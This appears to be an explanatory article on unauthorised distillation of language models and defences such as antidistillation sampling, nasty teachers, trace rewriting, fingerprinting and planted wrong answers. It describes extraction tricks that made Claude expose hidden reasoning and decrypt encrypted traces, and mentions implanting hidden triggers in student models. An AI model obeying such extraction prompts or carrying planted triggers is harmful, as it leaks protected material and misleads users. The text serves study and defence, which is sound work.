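# Altering AI outputs to sabotage, mark or influence models trained on them

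## What is distillation, and why do AI providers fight it?

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires the teacher's abilities. The companies that run the leading language models sell access to them, so anyone with an account can send prompts, save the responses and train a student on them. These companies, called providers, usually forbid this in their terms of service. American providers have accused Chinese developers of doing it anyway, and one provider counted well over a hundred million such exchanges in the summer of 2026. Providers have responded by banning accounts and hiding part of what their models write. They can also change the text they send to a suspected distiller (whoever trains the student) so that the student is weaker, can be traced, or has a trait the provider chose.

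### How one model learns from another's text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the better the token fits after the text so far. Software then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread over the candidate tokens. With three candidates whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most steps have several acceptable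 tokens, so a provider can adjust the logits slightly before the draw and still get text that reads well. Several techniques for altering outputs work at this point.

In training, the text already exists. The software computes the probability that the model gives to each actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its logits) to make those tokens more likely. The quantity it tries to reduce is the loss:

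L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the text. A token to which the student already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher wrote something the student would not have written.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set, such as worked solutions to programming problems. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating a text, a checker or another model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

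The simplest kind of distillation is fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. The distiller sends the teacher a large number of prompts, stores the replies and trains the student to predict them token by token. A company that distils its own model can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each step, but an outsider normally sees only the tokens the teacher produced. A teacher can also score answers for reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude in this way, having it grade answers against rubrics.

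Training pushes the student towards every token in the teacher's transcripts, including mistakes, pet phrases and statistical quirks too faint for a reader to notice. This happens because the loss formula has no term that separates the teacher's skill from its habits. Any attempt to affect a student by altering the text it trains on depends on this.

Distillation is a common and legitimate technique. Developers routinely use it to turn their large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic acknowledges in the same post that accuses its rivals. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours protecting the American lead, objects to cases where a developer uses deception or gets around access controls to reproduce a competitor's abilities.

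### Why reasoning traces are the prize

Current models usually write a reasoning trace, a long stretch of working, before they give a final answer. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 42, the answer alone gives a student model a token or two to learn from and doesn't show the method. The trace may run to thousands of tokens, and it includes the teacher model's choice of approach, its intermediate results and the points where it caught an error and went back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls such traces a prime target for this reason.

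In November, OpenAI published an experiment comparing students that received exact reasoning traces with students that received high-level summaries. After fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, the students given exact traces performed better on coding and defensive security tasks, according to O'Shei's summary in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). The benefit may also extend beyond the subject matter of the transcripts. Anthropic says in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that distillation from a frontier model can help a student towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either field. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which affects performance on nearly every task.

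Providers therefore tend to show customers a summary and keep the trace encrypted or on their own servers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them, because the trace is often where errors in an automated process first become visible.

### Why providers object

Providers' most obvious motive is commercial. For the price of some subscriptions, a distiller gets what the provider spent years and a great deal of computing power building. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported that OpenAI used the phrase "free-ride" about DeepSeek in a February 2026 memo to US lawmakers.

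In public, providers put more weight on safety. They train their models to refuse requests such as help with biological weapons, and Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep those refusals. This is plausible because a student model fine-tuned on millions of helpful coding transcripts is trained on few examples of refusals, and the distiller has no obligation to add any. A distilled model is not necessarily unsafe, though, since its developer can add safeguards.

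Anthropic's third argument is that distillation makes American export controls on advanced chips look as if they have failed. The company says Chinese progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic has long supported the controls, so it has a stake in this interpretation. The argument also depends on how much the copied text contributed to that progress, which is hard for outsiders to determine.

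### The alleged campaigns

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September threat report named more companies and gave much larger numbers.

| Company (models) | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
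|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |

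The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times the February total, although the periods differ. Alibaba accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic had earlier attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to SCSP. If both counts are right, either Alibaba's daily traffic more than tripled after early June or Anthropic later traced more of the spring traffic to it.

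Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. By its account the distillers came in through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk with false identities and resell the access. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with the requests of unrelated customers. The September report describes several other routes:

- Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer.
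- Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into the full trace.
- Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.
- SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from data vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

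The last two matter to anyone considering altering outputs, because the account receiving the text may belong to a reseller, and the reader may be a paying customer who knows nothing about distillation.

OpenAI's complaint concerns a smaller campaign that used similar methods. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes an effort that began in the first week of July to extract protected reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it shut the operation down. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt and transcribe it. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people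 working for Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected.

### What the accused say, and what rests on the accusers' word

Moonshot's most direct reply came in July, before the September reports. After the release of its Kimi K3 model, Huang Zhenxin, the company's head of enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited original changes to its architecture, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). The same article reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, attacked K3 on other grounds but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence for the distillation claims. Huang's denial does not rule out that K3 trained partly on Claude's text, because a model can do so and still owe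 its strength mainly to new architecture.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September allegations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

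The exchange counts and the attributions to particular companies are the providers' own claims. Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it has, including matching internet addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata that fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Johnson notes that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". Although SCSP sympathizes with the providers, it describes the Claude counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

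The evidence for the extraction method itself is stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe nearly the same trick with encrypted reasoning, and outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August. The trick therefore very likely worked, but these reports are little evidence of who used it. The US government has sided with the providers, first in an April 2026 White House memorandum, quoted by the security think tank CNAS (2026), and then in a September 2026 joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic describes campaigns against its Opus models.

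The case is weakest on how much the copying helped. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development, and Anthropic says that Claude's traces helped train three generations of Qwen. Public test scores cannot confirm either claim, because home-grown engineering would produce the same kind of trend as copying. On the composite index that SCSP reproduces, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, and about 9 by November 2025.

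### Degrade, mark, implant

Account bans have limited effect because the proxy services replace banned accounts with new ones, and transcripts bought from a reseller involve no suspicious account. Providers are therefore also interested in altering the outputs themselves. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without harming legitimate customers. Altered outputs can serve three different aims, and a technique that achieves one may do nothing for the others.

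Degrading a student means making it weaker. *Antidistillation Sampling* describes a method that chooses the teacher's tokens so that they are less useful for training. A speaker presenting the method at the research organisation FAR.AI showed student accuracy falling from 62% to about 45%, while the teacher still got about 80% of its problems right. The altered traces looked mostly reasonable but occasionally contained out-of-place text, such as computer-protocol codes in a word problem about schoolchildren's money.

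Marking makes the student model identifiable, and it need not reduce the student's abilities. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) treat marking and degrading as separate goals in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. To mark a student, a provider rewrites its reasoning traces so that a model trained on them picks up a pattern the provider can later test for, much as a mapmaker might draw a nonexistent street and look for it on a competitor's map.

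Implanting means giving the student a lasting tendency that the provider has chosen, such as refusing to discuss some subject or writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. A distiller who checks only whether the student solves problems could miss the tendency, and reading the training text may not reveal it either. In experiments on what researchers call subliminal learning, students picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

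## How does antidistillation sampling work?

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) degrades a student by changing which tokens the teacher produces. Yash Savani, Asher Trockman and six colleagues published the method in *Antidistillation Sampling* at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025. Each time the teacher produces a token, the provider's software estimates how much every candidate would harm a student that trained on it, then makes the harmful candidates somewhat more likely. The provider doesn't have to retrain the teacher or edit the finished text. The estimate is difficult because it has to cover the whole vocabulary at every position and still be fast enough to run while a customer waits.

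### Two requirements and one formula

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) aims to keep a student from gaining anything by training on the teacher's traces, while keeping the teacher about as accurate as it was. Either goal is easy to achieve alone, the first by outputting random characters and the second by leaving the output unaltered. To achieve both in part, ADS adds a second term to the ordinary sampling formula.

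Let v be a candidate for the next token, and p_teacher(v) the probability the teacher gives it after the text so far. Let τ be the temperature, which the softmax formula above called T. Ordinary sampling draws v with a probability proportional to exp(log p_teacher(v) / τ). ADS draws it with a probability proportional to

exp( log p_teacher(v) / τ + λ · Δ(v) )

where Δ(v) is the harm that training on v would do to a student, and λ is a number the provider sets. With λ at zero the formula is ordinary sampling again. Raising λ gives more weight to harm and less to what the teacher would normally write.

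The formula adds the two terms inside an exponential, so their effects multiply. At a temperature of 1, a token's new probability is proportional to p_teacher(v) × exp(λΔ(v)). A token with a one-in-a-million chance under the teacher is unlikely to appear unless its Δ is very large, so at moderate λ the text stays close to what the teacher might have written anyway. At this temperature, the exponential form also gives the highest average harm of all distributions that differ from the teacher's by the same amount, as measured by the standard Kullback–Leibler divergence.

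### The harm from one training step

The provider doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it measures harm on a proxy model, which it chooses to stand in for the student. It also needs worked examples of the task it wants to protect. In the paper, these are reasoning traces that the teacher wrote for held-out problems, meaning problems that the student isn't trained on. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on those traces.

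Now suppose a distiller trains on the token v. Fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that makes v more likely. That direction is the gradient of log p_proxy(v), a list with one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which log p_proxy(v) rises as that weight increases. After a single training step of size η, the weights are

θ⁺ = θ + η ∇log p_proxy(v; θ)

and the harm is the change in the held-out loss:

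Δ(v) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

A positive Δ means that the proxy is worse at the protected task after learning v than it was before.

Nobody could compute this directly while serving customers. Each token of the answer would require a trial update for every token in the vocabulary, and a run over the held-out traces after each update. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 300-token answer would take 30 million trial updates.

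Calculus removes part of the work. When η is small, the change in the loss is nearly proportional to η, and as η approaches zero

Δ(v) / η → ⟨ ∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p_proxy(v; θ) ⟩

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. If a proxy has only two weights and ∇ℓ = (2, −1), its loss rises when the first weight goes up or the second goes down. A token whose gradient is (1, 1) has an inner product of 2 − 1 = 1, so learning it makes the proxy worse. A token whose gradient is (−1, 1) has an inner product of −2 − 1 = −3, so learning it improves the proxy. The step size η is the same for every token, so the provider can fold it into λ.

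The held-out traces now affect the calculation only through ∇ℓ, which the provider can compute once in advance. But the provider would still need to compute a separate gradient for each candidate token at each position, which is far too slow.

### Two forward passes in place of a gradient per token

This inner product is the rate at which the loss rises as the weights move towards making v more likely. Because an inner product is the same in either order, it is also the rate at which log p_proxy(v) rises as the weights move in the direction that increases the loss. This direction is the same for every token, so it doesn't have to be computed separately for each one, which makes the method practical.

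So the provider computes g = ∇ℓ(θ) once and makes two copies of the proxy. It shifts the weights of one copy a small distance ε along g, and those of the other the same distance the opposite way. The estimate of harm is

Δ̂(v) = [ log p_proxy(v; θ + εg) − log p_proxy(v; θ − εg) ] / 2ε

Running a model once on the text so far, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once. Two forward passes, one through each copy of the proxy, therefore give Δ̂ for the entire vocabulary.

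The first copy is slightly worse than the original proxy at the protected task, and the second is slightly better. Tokens with a high Δ̂ are those that the worse copy would write more often than the better one. Each copy's probabilities sum to 1, so a token can be more probable in one copy than in the other only if other tokens are less probable. Wherever the copies differ, some candidate tokens would therefore harm the student and others would help it.

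If ε is too large, the straight-line approximation fails, and if it is too small, the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic obscure the difference between the copies. Savani and colleagues settled on 0.01. They also tried computing the derivative exactly, which gave similar results but made generation about eight times slower, because the exact calculation could not use the fast code these models normally run on.

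The full procedure is short:

1. Before serving anyone, compute g from the proxy's loss on the held-out traces and store the two shifted copies.
2. For each new token, run the teacher and both copies once on the text so far.
3. Subtract one copy's log-probabilities from the other's and divide by 2ε, which gives Δ̂ for every token.
4. Draw the next token in proportion to exp(log p_teacher / τ + λΔ̂), add it to the text and go back to step 2.

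Step 4 adds the teacher's score for a token to the proxy's score for the same token. This is simplest when both models split text into tokens the same way, which is one reason to take the proxy from the teacher's family. The student can come from any family, since it receives only text.

### A worked example

Suppose that the teacher has three candidates for its next token, and that λ and τ are both 1.

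| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Estimated harm, Δ̂ | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Multiplier, exp(Δ̂) | 0.607 | 1.649 | 1 |
| Probability × multiplier | 0.364 | 0.495 | 0.100 |
| Probability under ADS | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The last row shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.959. Ordinary sampling would pick A twice as often as B, but ADS makes B the most likely choice. B was already a reasonable choice under the teacher's original probabilities, so a reader who saw it in the text would have no reason to be suspicious.

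In general, B overtakes A when λ(Δ̂_B − Δ̂_A) is greater than log(p_A / p_B) / τ. Here the threshold is log 2, or about 0.69. At λ = 0.5, A would still lead by 0.49 to 0.40. If the teacher had been nearly certain, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the same harm estimates at λ = 1 would have left A at 0.96, and B could not have overtaken it until λ passed 4.6. (The value 1 is only for convenience. The useful range depends on the size of g and can be much lower.)

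ADS therefore mostly changes the teacher's output where no next token is much more likely than the others. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found that the more evenly the teacher's probability was spread at a position, the more often ADS changed the top token there. They also found that the strangest insertions tend to come at the start of a trace and between paragraphs, where the text could continue in many ways.

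The multiplication is meant to keep the text plausible, but it offers limited protection. ADS scores one token at a time, without accounting for what will follow. Once an odd token is in the text, the teacher has to continue from it, which makes more odd tokens likely. Libon and colleagues reproduce a trace in which the teacher correctly calculates that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then inserts the word "Palest", repeats the answer and fills line after line with "xD". Some traces go on like this until they reach the length limit.

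### What the experiments found

The main experiments used three small, freely available models. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion weights. The student came from a different developer, Meta, than the proxy, as could easily happen in practice.

Savani and colleagues used questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (problems from mathematics competitions) and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects). They had the teacher write traces for 70% of each set's training questions and kept the other 30% for computing g. Then they fine-tuned the student on the traces and tested it on separate questions. They repeated this at many values of λ and plotted the student's accuracy against the teacher's.

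On GSM8K, one setting lowered the student's accuracy from 65% to 56% and the teacher's from 90% to 89%. The student also lost accuracy on MATH and MMLU, while the teacher lost fairly little. The table compares the GSM8K result with two at stronger settings.

| Test | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, light setting | 1 point | 9 points |
| GSM8K, stronger setting | 15 points | 30 points |
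| GSM8K, rerun by Libon and colleagues | about 20 points | about 40 points |

The first row has the most favorable ratio, but it warrants the most caution because the researchers fitted smooth curves through scattered results, and much of a one-point change in a teacher's score could be due to chance. The two-to-one ratio at stronger settings is more dependable because a separate group at ETH Zurich obtained it with the same three models.

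The effect also varied by task. Conference slides for *Antidistillation Sampling* show the student losing roughly 10, 20 and 3 points on three tests as the teacher lost its first five points on each. The 3-point result is marked "Hard task, academic scale". That test is presumably MATH, where a student of this size gains less from even the best traces, so altering them does less harm.

#### Is it more than noise?

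Any damage to the teacher's text might damage a student, so a fall in the student's score proves little without a comparison. Savani and colleagues used two. In the first they left out the harm term and raised the temperature until the teacher was equally inaccurate. Hot sampling makes a text erratic in a general way, with no particular student in view. It turned out to be a poor defence. At the light GSM8K setting it did the student no harm at all, and the teacher's accuracy had to fall to about 20% before the student did worse than it had without any distillation. ADS reached that point with the teacher still at 70%. (The undistilled student had some help here, since the researchers put a few worked examples in its prompt.)

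For the second comparison, they computed Δ̂ as usual and then shuffled its values randomly among the tokens. This kept the size and spread of the disturbance to the teacher's probabilities the same, but removed its connection with how much each token would harm a student. The shuffled values didn't work as well, which is good evidence that Δ̂ identifies particular tokens that are bad for a student to learn, and that ADS doesn't work merely by disturbing the teacher's probabilities.

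It is less clear that the estimate should carry over to a real student. The derivation assumes one tiny training step, on one token, from the proxy's starting weights, whereas a real student starts from different weights and takes many steps on whole batches of text. The estimate might still transfer because language models learn from similar text and so end up alike in many respects, but only a test could show whether they are alike enough.

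As the student trained, its loss on the altered traces fell, as in any successful run, but its loss on held-out problems rose. Learning from the traces made it worse at the task. A distiller who watched only the training loss would miss this, but checking the student on clean held-out problems would reveal it. The results were broadly similar when the teacher, proxy and student all came from the Qwen family or all from Llama.

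The experiments gave the provider an advantage it could not expect in practice, because the held-out problems came from the same collection as the distiller's questions. It was as if the provider had guessed the distiller's purpose exactly. A company that computed g from mathematics problems would be in a weaker position against a distiller collecting computer code, but the experiments don't measure how much weaker.

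#### What counts as a good answer

The teacher's accuracy also overstates the quality of the output a customer would receive. To score a trace, the researchers added a "Final Answer" heading to the end and let the model generate up to 32 more tokens, so a trace full of nonsense could still count as correct if the model then gave the right answer.

One published example, from a setting where the teacher's accuracy is about 71%, is a response to a question about a painter's monthly sales. The response opens with the name of a computer protocol and several repetitions of "fiber", followed by a statement that it isn't designed to help with sales calculations. It then starts again and reaches the correct answer, $1,200. The scoring method counts this as a success, although a paying customer would probably be dissatisfied with the irrelevant text.

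### Cost and scale

Zico Kolter, who co-wrote *Antidistillation Sampling*, called the method "not a practical approach yet" in an April 2025 talk on the paper.

The first is accuracy. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, judge that even a 10% relative fall in the teacher's performance would probably be too much for a provider to deploy. For a teacher that starts at 90% accuracy on GSM8K, that puts the floor at 81%. With the teacher just below that, at 80%, the student did worse than it would have after ordinary distillation, but still better than with no distillation at all. To deprive the student of any benefit, the provider would have to accept a teacher at 70%, about twice the fall that Javaheri and colleagues use as their limit. At settings a provider might plausibly accept, ADS therefore reduces the benefit of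 distillation but doesn't eliminate it. Even that reduction assumes the distiller trains on the text exactly as it arrives, and later experiments have tested distillers who don't.

The method also takes more computing power. For each token, the provider runs the teacher once and the proxy twice. With a teacher of 7 billion weights and a proxy of 3 billion, that is 13 billion weights' worth of work instead of 7 billion, or nearly double. The extra work is the same at every setting of λ above zero. A proxy of half a billion weights would add only about 14%, but it would also resemble a serious distiller's student less, and the method depends on that resemblance.

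These models are much smaller than commercial ones. The teacher has 7 billion weights and was distilled from DeepSeek's R1, a January 2025 model with 671 billion. The traces were also short, limited to 1,024 tokens on GSM8K and MMLU and 2,048 on MATH, while current models can write many thousands before they answer.

For a teacher with hundreds of billions of weights, two passes of a 3-billion-weight proxy would add very little computation. But the student might also have hundreds of billions of weights. A student that large already does grade-school arithmetic well, so a few thousand unusual tokens may affect it less than they affect Llama-3.2-3B. The published experiments don't include a proxy that is a hundredth of the student's size.

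### Choosing what to change in the student

The provider can choose a held-out loss ℓ that measures any capability, not only mathematics, because the derivation uses ℓ only through its gradient g. However, ℓ must vary smoothly with the proxy's weights. Accuracy doesn't, because an answer is either right or wrong and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it as it was. The probability that the proxy gives to good worked answers does vary smoothly, so Savani and colleagues used its logarithm.

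A provider worried mainly about hacking could compute g from traces of a model finding and exploiting software flaws. ADS would then favour tokens that made the proxy worse at that task, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same. Some of the harm would probably spread to the student's other abilities, because the same weights contribute to many abilities. If a distiller's prompts have little to do with hacking, few tokens in the replies will affect that ability much, and the provider may need a high λ to have any effect.

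The loss ℓ can measure something other than an ability. For example, it could be the logarithm of the probability that the proxy gives a particular reply to a particular question. The same formula would then favour tokens that make the reply more likely, pushing the student towards saying it. A provider could also reverse the sign of λ to select the tokens that teach best, which might suit a company distilling its own large model into a small one. In each case, the mathematics gives only the direction of the first small training step. Experiments would have to show whether the tendency survives a full training run, and the original paper tested only the loss of ability.

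Xu, Robey and colleagues, several of whom also worked on antidistillation sampling, note in conference slides that the loss function "can actually be anything we choose". Their 2026 paper, *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, replaces the loss on mathematics problems with the probability that the student picks words from a secret list, so that the provider can later recognise the student by its vocabulary. The list changes with the preceding words, so the provider can no longer compute one gradient in advance and reuse it for every token. The researchers instead use an approximation that needs only one extra forward pass of the proxy per token.

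## What other ways are there to make outputs worse for training?

Antidistillation sampling acts when the teacher draws a token. A provider can also act earlier, by retraining the teacher or transforming its logits, or later, by rewriting the finished trace or serving a wrong answer. The choice affects who bears the burden. Retraining uses some of the provider's computing time once, whereas a planted wrong answer harms every honest customer who receives it.

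### Retraining the teacher

The idea is older than the current dispute. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, described a "nasty teacher", an image classifier that labels pictures almost as well as a normal one but spoils students that imitate it. A classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and distillers trained their students to match the whole set. The small probabilities on wrong labels are useful to a student because they show which classes look alike. To corrupt them, the researchers trained the teacher to minimise

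L = cross-entropy − ω · KL(nasty ‖ normal)

The first term, cross-entropy, is the usual training loss and keeps the correct label most probable. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the nasty teacher's probabilities and those of a normally trained network. It is subtracted, so training pushes the two sets of probabilities apart. ω sets the balance between the two terms. After this training, the teacher's probabilities often had several peaks, so a picture of a bird might also get a high probability of being a dog.

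On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, making one teacher nasty lowered its accuracy from 81.85% to 80.26%. A small student reached 69% without a teacher, 72% with the normal teacher and 1.55% with the nasty one, barely better than guessing. Stronger students lost much less accuracy, in one case under two points. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) soon weakened the protection with methods that increased what students learned from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%.

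Someone distilling a commercial language model usually sees only its text, so corrupting the hidden probabilities helps only if it changes the words. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nasty teacher approach to text. It retrains only the teacher's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits. The loss has the same form as the nasty teacher's, except that it rewards distance from the predictions of small proxy students. A mask removes this reward for tokens in the final answer, so it applies only to the reasoning.

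DOGe assumes that text unlike anything a small model would write is also bad for that model to learn from, rather than estimating the harm as antidistillation sampling does. This assumption isn't obviously true, since good teaching material also contains things the student wouldn't have written.

The defense worked fairly well in the experiments. After 100 steps of defensive training on grade-school mathematics, the teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, and lost 2.4 on a set of science questions. Students with about a billion weights lost between 9 and 39 points across four tests. They did worse even on commonsense questions, although the defensive training had used only mathematics, which is encouraging for a provider that can't predict what a distiller wants a student to learn.

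How bad these losses are depends on the baseline, which the paper describes in one place as a student distilled from the unaltered teacher and in another as a student with no distillation. If the baseline had no distillation, copying the altered teacher made the students worse than leaving them alone. Some students may still have gained from copying it if the baseline was distilled from the unaltered teacher.

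DOGe adds no computation per token. A provider could keep two versions of the last layer and switch suspected accounts to the defensive one. But the strength of the defense is harder to control. With the weight on the adversarial term at 0.00001, the protection was modest, and at 0.0001 the performance of both teacher and students fell to near zero. Li and colleagues used 0.00003, and even at that weight their Gemini judge rated 19% to 31% of sampled traces as unnatural. Typical altered traces were readable but full of doubt and redundant checking, and a few mixed languages or lapsed into nonsense.

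### Transforming the logits

Some providers return probabilities along with the text, which gives a distiller more to copy. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a transformation that removes information useful to a student from the logits. It aims to reduce the conditional mutual information, I(X; Z | Y), where X is the input, Z the teacher's output and Y the correct label or token. This quantity measures how much the output reveals about the input once the correct answer is known.

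*Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) studies this quantity in classifiers, where it is easier to picture. Suppose the teacher gives one photograph of a cat a 9% chance of being a lynx and another a 1% chance. The student can learn something about each picture from that difference. If the teacher gives every cat photograph the same probabilities, the conditional mutual information is zero and the student learns little more than it would from the labels.

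Transforming the probabilities would remove some of the information that honest customers use to judge the model's confidence. It may not affect a distiller who trains on text alone, if it leaves the chosen words unchanged. The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI have described collected text, so this defence would protect probabilities that those distillers didn't need. A provider can also choose not to return probabilities at all.

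### Rewriting the finished trace

A rewriter receives the complete trace and can edit it without changing the answer. If the answer stays the same, so does the teacher's accuracy. The difficulty is finding edits that harm a student trained on the trace without making the trace worse for a reader.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) identifies two possible ways to make reasoning traces worse for training. Its method, PART, begins by removing self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". These words carry little information about the problem but are hard for student models to predict, so removing them takes away some of the strongest training signals.

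PART then moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. People have no trouble reading a lemma before its proof, but a language model that learns this order has to state a result before writing the steps that would help it find that result.

A small model with 1.5 billion weights does the rewriting, which adds about 4% to the computation for a teacher the size of DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over four tests in mathematics, coding and science, students trained on the rewritten traces scored 6 to 12 points lower than students trained on the originals. The largest student, with 32 billion weights, averaged 63.7 instead of 69.8. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition it scored 46.9 instead of 54.2, so it was weaker but still capable. Collecting more data didn't make up for the loss, since students given many rewritten traces still did worse than students given fewer originals.

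Honest users seem to lose little. Ding and colleagues collected 124 comparisons from 31 questionnaires, and most participants found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. But the questions were about how informative the traces were, and a customer checking for errors might miss having the "Wait" that marks where the model revised its reasoning.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, whose 2026 paper also uses rewriting to plant a watermark, give the rewriter more freedom. Their simplest version just instructs an assistant model to make the trace less useful for training while keeping its meaning and its answer. A stronger version searches for the instruction:

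1. A language model proposes several candidate instructions.
2. The rewriter applies each one to a set of traces.
3. Proxy students train on the results, and each instruction gets a score equal to the accuracy those students lose.
4. The language model sees the scores and proposes new candidates.

The search takes a lot of compute because every score requires training students, but it happens before deployment. After that, the provider runs one rewriting pass per response. The best result cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, whereas nasty teachers showed the reverse pattern. Ma and colleagues suggest that capable models are better at learning the corrupted reasoning. If stronger students still lose more at larger sizes, that matters a great deal, because providers worry most about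 distillers who are training large models.

### Planting wrong answers

A provider can also serve some bad answers, instead of making good ones hard to learn from. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this by asking the teacher to solve a problem but arrive at a wrong answer, so that the false response kept the teacher's usual style. These responses replaced the normal ones on a randomly chosen 5%, 15% or 30% of prompts.

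Jiang compared this with three strengths of paraphrasing, two length limits and the removal of all reasoning. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on 10,000 responses in mathematics, coding and general conversation. The last column shows the relative loss in quality of the responses customers would receive, averaged over the same three tests.

| Defence | Student, mathematics (%) | Student, coding (%) | Student, conversation (1–10) | Customers' loss |
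|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 0 |
| Paraphrase, light | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Paraphrase, medium | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Paraphrase, heavy | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers, 5% | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| Wrong answers, 15% | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| Wrong answers, 30% | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
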